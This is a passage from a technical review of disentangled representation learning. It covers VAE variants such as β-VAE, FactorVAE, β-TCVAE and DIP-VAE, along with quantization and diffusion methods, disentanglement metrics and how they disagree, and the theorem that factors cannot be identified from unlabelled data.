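where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder rebuilds the image from these noisy values. Training minimises

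reconstruction error + the sum over coordinates of KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

The reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For one coordinate it is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the coordinate adds nothing to the KL term, but the decoder receives only noise from it. To pass on information about the image, the encoder has to move the mean or reduce the noise, and either change raises the KL term. Both terms of the objective are in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

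### What beta changes

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1. Suppose that for some image a coordinate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its KL term is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or about 0.82 nats. If the coordinate lowers the reconstruction error by 2 nats, using it lowers the total loss by 1.18 when β = 1. When β = 4, the weighted KL term is 3.27, so using the coordinate raises the total loss by 1.27, and training pushes the network to stop using it.

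The network can also keep the coordinate but encode it less precisely. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the KL penalty is only 0.09 nats, but many different images could have led to the value the decoder receives, so it outputs a blurred compromise between them. Details that change only a few pixels disappear first, because encoding them reduces reconstruction error the least.

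Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement first improves and then worsens as β rises. If β is too high, the code can't hold all the factors separately, and the network combines several in one coordinate. The best value depends on the dataset and the network, and longer codes need a higher β.

The β-VAE paper tested the method on a dataset now known as dSprites, which has 737,280 pictures of a white heart, oval or square. The pictures cover every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the codes to identify the factor that pairs of pictures shared. β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2%, and an ordinary VAE scored 61.6%. Principal component analysis, a much older linear method, scored 84.9%.

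The result depended on details of the experiment. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) reports only 80.7% for β = 4 on the same shapes, slightly below the score of an ordinary VAE. The score reached 95.7% at β = 60, but the model then generated pictures that were hazy blobs.

The evidence from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, was visual. β-VAE had separate coordinates for head direction, emotion and hairstyle, while a single coordinate of the ordinary VAE changed head direction, emotion and gender together. On computer-generated faces, β-VAE separated lighting, vertical head angle and horizontal head angle.

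### Why factors line up with coordinates

The KL term limits how much information the code carries, but that alone doesn't explain why one coordinate should hold position and another size. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* suggests that this happens because some factors need more precision than others, and the encoder can adjust the noise only along individual coordinates.

Suppose a picture has two factors, position and size. Position must be encoded precisely, with a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1, because a shape that is a few pixels off matches the original badly. For size, a σ of 0.5 is enough. If the codes for the whole dataset follow a standard normal distribution, the average KL divergence for a coordinate is −ln σ. With one factor per coordinate, the total is 2.303 + 0.693 ≈ 3.00 nats.

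Suppose the encoder mixes the factors, so that one coordinate holds their sum and the other their difference, both divided by √2. The decoder needs both coordinates to recover position, so both must have a noise level of 0.1. The total is 4.61 nats, and the extra precision for size hardly improves the picture. The mixed code uses 1.61 nats more than the unmixed one, which adds 6.4 to the loss when β = 4.

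This argument fails when two factors need the same precision, as horizontal and vertical position do in dSprites, because mixing them then does not increase the loss. Higgins and colleagues found that coordinates usually lined up with the two positions anyway, but they say this is not guaranteed.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* also proposes a way to avoid the blur. It replaces the fixed multiplier with a target C for the total KL:

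loss = reconstruction error + γ|KL − C|

With γ set to 1,000, the KL divergence stays close to the target C, which rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps for dSprites. The network can encode only the most useful factor at first and adds others as C rises.

In one test, the network received the true factors and learned how precisely to transmit each one. The factors appeared in the expected order. At 3.1 nats, only position was right in the reconstructions. Size was right at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. When the network had to find the factors itself in a coloured version of dSprites, the reconstructions were sharp, and plots showed separate coordinates for position, size, shape and rotation, and three for colour. Such plots are the only evidence for the full method, which was not given a disentanglement score.

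### Three parts of the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the dataset, is the sum of three quantities:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much information the code contains about the image. The second is the *total correlation*, which measures dependence of any kind among the coordinates and is zero only if they are independent. The third measures how far each coordinate's overall distribution is from a standard normal.

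For example, two coordinates that each have a noise level of 0.5 and an overall standard normal distribution can carry either two independent factors or the same factor.

| | Two independent factors | The same factor twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.41 |
| Per-coordinate KL | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Penalty when β = 4 multiplies the sum | 5.55 | 5.55 |
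| Penalty when β = 4 multiplies only total correlation | 1.39 | 2.63 |

β-VAE penalises both codes equally. The code with two factors wins only because it passes on more information and so allows a better reconstruction. Raising the weight on total correlation alone penalises the duplicate directly and leaves the useful code as cheap as it was in an ordinary VAE.

Several methods published in 2017 and 2018 use this idea or something close to it.

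| Method | Change to the VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | More weight on all three parts |
| FactorVAE | More weight on total correlation, estimated by a second network |
| β-TCVAE | More weight on total correlation, estimated from each training batch |
| DIP-VAE | A penalty on correlations between coordinates and on variances other than 1 |
| Capacity schedule | A penalty on the gap between the whole KL term and a rising target |

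### Penalising total correlation

Computing total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every training step. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE, which estimates total correlation with a discriminator network. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate of the codes separately across the images in a batch, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If it gives a real code an 80% chance of being real, that code contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 nats, to the estimate. If the coordinates are already independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of codes, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

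On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Neither method could reliably separate shape, which takes three distinct values, while a VAE's coordinates are continuous. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the best runs of both methods scored 1.00, but many other runs mixed shape with size.

β-TCVAE, from Chen, Li and colleagues, has nearly the same objective but needs no second network, because a formula estimates total correlation from the current batch. It had the highest median score of the methods they compared on dSprites and computer-generated faces. Still, half of its runs could score poorly, although they differed from the good ones only in their random starting weights. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE in their dSprites tests, which used fully connected networks where Kim and Mnih had used convolutional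 ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tested correlated factors by making some combinations of horizontal and vertical head angle up to four times as common as others. β-TCVAE could still separate the two angles, but did so less often. Many real datasets contain stronger correlations. When the true factors depend on each other, a penalty on dependence discourages an accurate code.

On CelebA, β-TCVAE found 15 attributes, including baldness and face width, but some shared a coordinate. Moving one coordinate in one direction added a moustache, and moving it in the other added glasses. Another coordinate did the same with a smile and a shadow. Independence between coordinates does not prevent this, because it does not restrict what a single coordinate represents.

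Low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that a code of pure noise has a total correlation of zero. Independence also does not determine which factors the coordinates represent, which is one reason unsupervised disentanglement needs built-in assumptions.

### Penalising only correlation

Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE uses a simpler penalty, which pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity, so that coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. DIP-VAE only encourages this condition, while concept whitening imposes it by construction.

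One version, DIP-VAE-I, applies the penalty to the means, which keeps every coordinate in use. A factor may split across several coordinates if there are more coordinates than factors. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the noisy codes, so an unneeded coordinate can satisfy it with pure noise.

Like whitening, the covariance penalty misses some kinds of dependence. Positions in dSprites fill a square. If the encoder used the two diagonals as coordinates instead of the horizontal and vertical directions, the coordinates would still be uncorrelated but not independent, because a shape at the far end of one diagonal must be in the middle of the other. Without noise, their total correlation would be about 0.31 nats. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE do penalise this dependence, which may also help explain why β-VAE tends to find the horizontal and vertical directions.

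The advantage of DIP-VAE over β-VAE is sharper reconstructions. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-I scored about the same as β-VAE with β = 32 on Kumar and colleagues' own measure of disentanglement (3.69 against 3.72), but its reconstruction error was 0.090 instead of 0.157. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-I had the best result, 98.7%, on the classifier score that Higgins and colleagues used, but β-VAE with β = 60 looked better disentangled in the plots.

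*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) extends the β-TCVAE approach by splitting total correlation itself, over several rounds, into dependence between groups of coordinates and a remainder.

### The adversarial counterpart

InfoGAN, from 2016, trains a generator to turn random numbers into images and a discriminator to tell those images from real ones. Some of the random numbers form a code. InfoGAN has no encoder in the usual sense, but a third network is trained to recover the code from the generated image, so the generator learns to make each number in the code visible in the image. This rewards mutual information between code and image, which β-VAE penalises. Kim and Mnih cite InfoGAN as evidence that the penalty may be unnecessary.

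InfoGAN found some factors that β-VAE missed, such as sunglasses in CelebA, but it scored 73.5% on dSprites in Higgins and colleagues' tests. Kim and Mnih tried a more stable version of InfoGAN with a separate code for the three shapes, but it learned only size cleanly and put position information into the shape code. They suspect the method is sensitive to network design, which they did not tune extensively.

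### Codes with a few allowed values

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) drops the KL term and restricts the code instead. Each coordinate can take only ten values, which the network learns, and the encoder's output is rounded to the nearest one. With three coordinates, 30 learned numbers produce 1,000 possible codes. Each number appears in 100 of those codes, so changing it affects many images. This should make it easier for each value to keep the same meaning across codes. The method also uses unusually strong weight decay, which favours simple mappings between codes and images.

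They compared the method with earlier ones on four datasets. Shapes3D contains simple coloured shapes, MPI3D contains photographs of a robot arm, and the other two contain more complex computer-drawn scenes. They scored each method on modularity, the degree to which each coordinate carries information about only one factor. The maximum score is 1.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | Quantized autoencoder |
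|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Without the weight decay, the quantized autoencoder's average fell to 0.63. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues say they do not understand why the method works so well. They suggest it may suit the benchmarks too closely, because the true factors in these datasets also take a limited number of values. The method's score on real photographs was much lower than on Shapes3D, but still the best in the table.

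*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines quantization with a penalty on total correlation, adapted to codes without noise, and a penalty on interactions in the decoder. The second penalty makes the effect of changing one coordinate depend as little as possible on the others. It is zero if a pixel's brightness is z₁ + z₂, because changing z₁ always has the same effect, but not if the brightness is z₁z₂, because the effect of z₁ then depends on z₂. The penalty therefore favors the additive structure of a neural additive model, in a network that generates an image instead of a prediction.

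The original form of that penalty measures interactions by their second derivatives, which an autoencoder can reduce simply by stretching the code. Tripod prevents this by dividing by the overall size of the second derivatives. Combining the three restrictions in their original forms worked badly.

Tripod's average modularity over four image benchmarks was 0.78, only slightly above the 0.76 in the earlier study of quantization, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues report that, in their own tests, Tripod clearly beat versions with only one or two of its restrictions.

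### Diffusion and flow models

VAEs tend to generate blurry images, so recent work builds on diffusion models, which generate much sharper ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and uses a network to remove it step by step. These models do not naturally produce a short code, so the designer has to add one.

*DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a trained diffusion model and splits the change the model makes at each step into several parts, each depending on the representation of one discovered factor. *DiffSDA* (2025) works on video, audio and time series. It separates what stays fixed in a sequence, such as who is speaking, from what changes, which is a coarser goal than one factor per coordinate. It trains with a single standard diffusion loss instead of several penalties that need balancing.

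Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, use a related kind of generator that moves from noise to a compressed image along a straight path. At each position in the compressed image, the network learns the velocity, which is the final value minus the starting noise. If the noise is 0.2 and the final value is 1.0, the velocity is 0.8.

A separate encoder produces a vector for each factor, and the network divides the velocity among the factors. For example, if the velocity is 0.8, two factors with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 receive 0.72 and 0.08. A penalty on similarity between the factors' velocity maps discourages redundant factors.

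Because every factor receives a share of the same velocity, two maps have zero similarity only if their factors act on different parts of the image. This works for separating an object from its background, but much less well for separating one object's colour from its shape, since both affect the same region.

Chi and colleagues report higher disentanglement scores than earlier methods on several datasets, though some of these benchmarks leave little room for improvement. On Cars3D, a set of car images, they list a score of 0.906 out of 1 for FactorVAE, a 2018 method.

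The flow model also changes what a reader has to interpret, because each of its factors is a whole vector, while a β-VAE coordinate is a single number that a person can raise or lower while watching the picture. Separating the vectors from one another does not separate the properties mixed together inside each one.

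## How is disentanglement scored, and do the scores agree?

Published scores for disentanglement models, such as 99.2% for β-VAE and 0.82 for FactorVAE on dSprites, come from different tests, so readers can't compare them directly. Nearly all of these tests need images whose true factors are known, usually images drawn by a program. The alternative is to judge generated images by eye, which Kim and Mnih consider too subjective for comparing methods and too slow, because someone would have to inspect many images from many training runs.

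### Three properties

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, define three properties that a score can test:

- *disentanglement*: each coordinate holds at most one factor;
- *completeness*: each factor sits in a single coordinate;
- *informativeness*: the code as a whole keeps the information about the factors.

Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are also called modularity, compactness and explicitness, respectively. A code can be disentangled but not complete if it stores position in two coordinates, or complete but not disentangled if it packs position and size into one.

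### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The β-VAE score of Higgins and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Choose a factor, such as size, and generate pairs of images that share it but differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode both images of each pair and take the absolute difference in each coordinate.
3. Average the differences over the pairs. If size has its own coordinate, the average there is close to zero.
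4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor the pairs shared. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

Kim and Mnih found that a model can score 100% while missing a factor completely. Their example is a β-VAE that encodes horizontal position, vertical position and size but not rotation. When the two images in each pair share a rotation, none of the three coordinates is near zero, and the classifier learns to label this pattern "rotation".

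The FactorVAE score also holds one factor fixed. It divides each coordinate's variance within a batch by that coordinate's variance over the whole dataset, then picks the coordinate with the lowest result. After many batches, it assigns each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate was picked. The score is the share of batches that this rule classifies correctly. The β-VAE that ignores rotation can no longer get a perfect score, because no coordinate varies less when rotation is fixed. A code that stores position twice can still get a perfect score, because the rule assigns both coordinates to position.

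### Scores that compare coordinates

The other main scores start from a table of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor, then summarise the table in one number.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues, looks at the two coordinates that share the most information with a factor:

MIG for one factor = (highest mutual information − second highest) / entropy of the factor

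If shape is a factor with three equally common values, its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the coordinate most informative about shape has 0.9 nats of mutual information with it and the next has 0.3, the score for shape is (0.9 − 0.3)/1.10 = 0.55. The full score is the average over all factors. Subtracting the second-highest value penalises codes that spread a factor over several coordinates, whether by copying it or by rotating the axes.

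*Separated attribute predictability* (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues, takes the same kind of gap but measures how well a single coordinate predicts the factor. The measure is the R² of a linear fit for a continuous factor and the accuracy of a simple threshold for a categorical one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SAP can be high even when one coordinate encodes two factors. The SAP scores of 3.69 and 3.72 on CelebA are presumably percentage points, since the difference between two accuracies can't exceed 1. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes a version with fixed bounds.

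The three DCI scores of Eastwood and Williams measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. A predictor learns each factor from the whole code, and the table records how important each coordinate was to it. To score a coordinate's disentanglement, one rescales its importances to add up to 1 and computes

1 − entropy / highest possible entropy

With two factors, a coordinate with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53, and one with equal importances scores 0. The overall score averages these, giving more weight to coordinates that matter more for prediction. Completeness applies the same formula to one factor across all the coordinates. Informativeness was originally the prediction error, where lower is better, but some later papers report R² instead.

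### Two codes in opposite order

Suppose position p and size s vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One code rotates them by 30 degrees:

z₁ = 0.87p + 0.50s and z₂ = −0.50p + 0.87s

Another code stores position exactly but omits size. A linear formula fully recovers both factors from the rotated code, but each coordinate of that code mixes them.

| Score | Rotated code | Position only |
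|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 100% | 100% |
| FactorVAE score | 100% | 50% |
| Informativeness (R² of a linear predictor) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DCI disentanglement (linear predictor) | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The FactorVAE score is higher for the rotated code, whereas DCI disentanglement is higher for the code that has lost half the factors. The FactorVAE score does not reflect the rotation because it depends only on which variance is lowest. Fixing position leaves variances of 0.25 and 0.75, and fixing size leaves 0.75 and 0.25, so which one is lowest always identifies the factor. Here the score would detect misalignment only for a rotation of about 45 degrees, although Chen, Li and colleagues say it detects codes that are not aligned with the factors.

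Such reversals also occur with trained models. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-I beat β-VAE (β = 60) on the β-VAE score, but its SAP score was only 0.19, against 0.55 for β-VAE. Kumar and colleagues think the SAP ranking was right because it matched what they saw in the plots.

### Agreement across thousands of models

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest comparison, covering more than 14,000 models trained on eight datasets. It also includes Modularity, which is computed from mutual information, and the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a coordinate can shift when other factors change.

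Most scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two variants, one with coloured shapes and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as the background. On the other five datasets, they agreed only mildly. Modularity was the main exception to this agreement, and IRS also agreed poorly with the rest. The two pairs of scores that agreed most closely were β-VAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

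Two metrics can correlate across thousands of models and still disagree widely about individual ones. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the DIP-VAE-I scored 0.33 and 0.94. A likely reason is that DIP-VAE-I tends to split a factor across several latent dimensions, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

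MIG agreed surprisingly well with DCI disentanglement, given that MIG measures completeness and should be closer to SAP. To find out why, Locatello and colleagues combined every way of estimating the table with every way of summarising it. When they used the same table for all the scores, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always agreed strongly with one another, and less with DCI disentanglement. The usual SAP table, from a linear classifier trained on one coordinate at a time, has many small entries that they suspect are spurious.

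Changing only the table often changed the ranking of the models, by an amount that depended on the dataset. It could also change which factors appeared most entangled. For one model of Shapes3D, these were object colour and size in the table from boosted trees, but viewing angle and wall colour in the mutual information table.

Eastwood and Williams had already seen the effect of the predictor in their own experiments, on computer-drawn teapots with five factors.

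| Model | Disentanglement, linear predictor | Disentanglement, random forest | Prediction error, linear predictor | Prediction error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN's code looks the most informative when the predictor is linear, but less informative than either VAE's code when it is a random forest. The VAEs' codes evidently contain more information about the factors than InfoGAN's, but a linear predictor can't extract it.

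The score also depends on the formula used to summarise the table. Suppose a coordinate shares 0.9 nats with one factor, 0.3 with another and none with a third. The DCI formula gives it 0.49, while Modularity, which squares the values, gives it 0.94. According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a score should rise linearly with the quality it measures, because otherwise the gap between two models' scores is hard to interpret.

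Scores also differ in whether they include the noise that a VAE adds to its code. Most use only the means, and *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) warns that this can give inaccurate results. For example, a coordinate with a mean of 0.01 for squares, −0.01 for ovals and a noise level of 1 gives the decoder almost no information about the shape, but its mean identifies the shape perfectly. MIG originally included the noise, but Locatello and colleagues computed MIG from the means to match the other scores.

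Computing a score twice gave similar rankings with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable rankings with 100, though the FactorVAE score and IRS were the most stable. Of the scores they tested, Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally applied to both the boosted-tree table and the mutual information table.

### Correlated factors

Most of these scores rely on the factors being independent. Suppose an object's colour has three equally common values (an entropy of 1.10 nats) and shares 0.5 nats of mutual information with its shape. A perfect code, with one coordinate for colour and one for shape, then has a MIG for colour of only (1.10 − 0.5)/1.10 = 0.55, the same as the imperfect code in the earlier example.

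*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) considers factors that are correlated. For example, most bananas are yellow, so a coordinate that encodes a banana's shape also carries information about its colour. The paper proposes two conditions that still make sense in this case. A coordinate is *minimal* for a factor if it gives no further information about the image once the factor is known. It is *sufficient* if it contains all the information the image holds about the factor. The banana coordinate can meet both conditions, because it carries no information about colour beyond what the shape implies. The oracle impurity score similarly allows for correlations between labelled concepts.

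Almudévar and Ortega report that their scores work for both independent and dependent factors. But no score can separate factors that always change together. If every banana were yellow and nothing else were yellow, a perfect coordinate for "banana" would also be a perfect coordinate for "yellow".

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a test for real data. A small network learns to predict one factor from the representation. The researchers then alter another factor in the input and measure how much less accurate the prediction becomes. For example, one could change the colours in photographs of dogs and check whether the network still recognises the breeds. The test needs labels for one factor and a way to alter the other, but not a complete list of factors. It measures whether the representation as a whole keeps the two factors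 apart, not whether each factor has its own coordinate.

Papers on new methods still use the older scores, even for correlated data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports results on Shapes3D after adding correlations between some of the factors. With two correlated pairs, the FactorVAE score rose from 0.975 to 0.997, while the DCI score fell from 0.837 to 0.806. Both changes are within the variation between the three training runs, so they provide little evidence about the effect of correlation.

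### Large codes and few examples

Researchers developed the scores for representations with about ten coordinates. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) added BYOL, an image network with a much larger representation, to the usual comparison. With BYOL included, the scores often ranked the models differently, especially BYOL itself.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes they built directly from known factors, so that training could not affect the results. They focused on DCI disentanglement, R² and the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the strength of the correlations. MCC was the most common choice in the 62 papers they reviewed from neighbouring fields, with 25 relying on it, nine on R² and two on DCI.

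Correlation between factors can raise the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) even when a code doesn't disentangle them. For example, a code might mix position p and size s in its two coordinates, p + 0.8s and 0.8p + s. Its MCC is 0.78 if position and size are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9. Codes that kept only one of several factors also got a perfect MCC, because the score leaves out factors that aren't paired with a coordinate.

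Extra coordinates also inflated the scores. For a code in which every coordinate mixed all five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was just as mixed. In a test with half as many coordinates as examples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, because some random coordinates correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. A language model layer with 4,096 coordinates would therefore need more than 40,000 examples. That threshold is only a rough guide, because by their own formula the chance correlation is about √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n examples, which depends much more on n than on m. For 4,096 coordinates and 400 examples, it is about 0.2.

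They advise researchers to report the score of a random code of the same size, and to use several scores when there are more coordinates than factors. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) follows the second recommendation by reporting MCC, R² and DCI together. None of this tests VAEs as such, because the constructed codes contained no encoder noise and no categorical factors.

Joshi and colleagues prefer R² for correlated factors. But any rotation of the true factors also gets a perfect R², so the score doesn't measure whether each factor has its own coordinate. Eastwood and Williams note that if an image depends linearly on factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. Disentanglement and completeness scores then depend on which rotation the model happened to learn.

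## Why can disentangled factors not be learned from unlabelled data alone?

The rotation that Eastwood and Williams noted for linear images is one case of a wider problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that two or more independent factors can always be mixed, in infinitely many ways, without changing the distribution of the data. Unlabelled images alone therefore provide no evidence about which set of factors is the real one.

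### Two programs that draw the same pictures

Suppose a program draws a shape whose position z₁ and size z₂ are independent standard normal numbers. Define two new coordinates:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π)e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on z₁² + z₂². Expanding the squares gives a² + b² = z₁² + z₂². The change of coordinates turns and flips the plane but does not stretch it, so a and b have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are therefore also independent standard normals.

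A second program can start from a and b, compute the position as (a + b)/√2 and the size as (a − b)/√2, and draw the shape as before. For a position of 1 and a size of 0.2, a is 0.85 and b is 0.57, and the second program turns these back into 1 and 0.2. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But raising a by 1 in the second program raises position and size by 0.71 each. An encoder that outputs position and size is therefore perfectly disentangled for the first program and completely entangled for the second.

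### From normal factors to any independent factors

The theorem covers any factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) with d > 1 and a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such factors there are infinitely many invertible functions f with

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, and P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u

The first condition holds almost everywhere and means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The second means that f(z) has the same distribution as z. The proof builds f from the normal case:

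1. Replace each factor with its percentile, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors, and infinitely many matrices suit that step. With two factors, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

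If two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the values 0.9 and 0.5, their normal values are 1.28 and 0. The mixing used above turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Changing only the second factor, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes both new coordinates, to 0.97 and 0.50. The new coordinates are exactly independent, so a penalty on total correlation can't detect this mixing, although it can detect a plain rotation of a square.

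Locatello and colleagues point out that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published similar results in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from a mixture of them. Their own contribution is an explicit construction in which every coordinate depends on every factor.

### What the theorem rules out

No method can find the true factors from unlabelled samples for every possible source of data, however many samples it has. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with classification from labelled examples, where even a simple nearest-neighbour method approaches the best answer as the data grow.

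A method may still succeed on particular data, but only if training favours one of the equally good solutions and that solution matches the true factors. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and say that both the model and the data must supply them. For example, a network that favours simple decoders might avoid the warped coordinates in the evenly spread case, because undoing them takes a complicated curved function. The same preference would not help with the normal factors, because a single linear layer can undo the rotation.

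### Why a VAE prefers some axes

A VAE's prior is a standard normal distribution, which is unchanged by rotation. The model favours particular axes because the encoder can adjust its noise only along individual coordinates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, work out which axes this restriction favours. They think designers adopted it mainly for convenience.

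Their example is a decoder that turns two coordinates into three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

If the noise on x and y has standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, it adds an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². The coefficients 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), which describe how x and y affect the output. When the noise is small, it affects the KL term almost entirely through the product p = σₓσᵧ. For a fixed p, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3)p, or about 24.5p, and reaching it requires much less noise on x than on y.

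If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. The smallest error from the noise more than doubles, to 52.4p, even though the rotated code carries the same information and has the same KL divergence.

The smallest error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes the lengths but not the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. The product of the lengths equals that area if the columns are perpendicular and exceeds it otherwise. Training therefore favours coordinates with perpendicular effects on the output, as principal component analysis does. In a nonlinear decoder, the argument applies locally, around each image.

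Perpendicular axes need not be the true ones. The columns in the example are not quite perpendicular, and rotating the code by about five degrees would lower the error further, to 23.2p. If x and y were the true factors, a perfectly trained VAE would miss them by about five degrees.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because a VAE maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data rather than the probability itself, and a rotation can change the bound without changing the probability. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) demonstrates this by rotating the best solution of a linear model.

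Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the noise correlate across coordinates. On dSprites, β-VAE's score on a variant of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09. The preference for aligning with the axes can be slight, though. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026), the codes for a rotating factor form a ring. Separate noise levels turned the ring into a rounded square with its sides along the axes, but lowered the loss by only 0.011.

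### The 12,600-model study

To test how reliably such preferences lead to disentanglement, Locatello and colleagues trained models with six methods: β-VAE, β-VAE with a rising capacity target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both forms of DIP-VAE. They trained 12,600 models in total, using seven datasets, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. All the models had the same network design and a code of ten coordinates. They fixed the settings in advance and computed six disentanglement scores. Their comparison of more than 14,000 models extends this study.

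No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A bad setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings matter more than the choice of method. This is true of seeds and settings combined, but the method's share of 37% is larger than the 22 points that penalty strength adds and not far below the seed's share. The researchers also note that some methods might have done better with penalty strengths other than the six they tested.

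The variation between seeds would matter less if users could recognise a good run, but they can't compute the disentanglement scores without the true factors, which unlabelled data doesn't include. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and total correlation showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement.

Another option is to find the best setting on a dataset with known factors and reuse it elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues compared models trained with a setting chosen this way with randomly selected models. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well, so a figure of about 50% means that choosing it this way did not help.

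| | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another disentanglement score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

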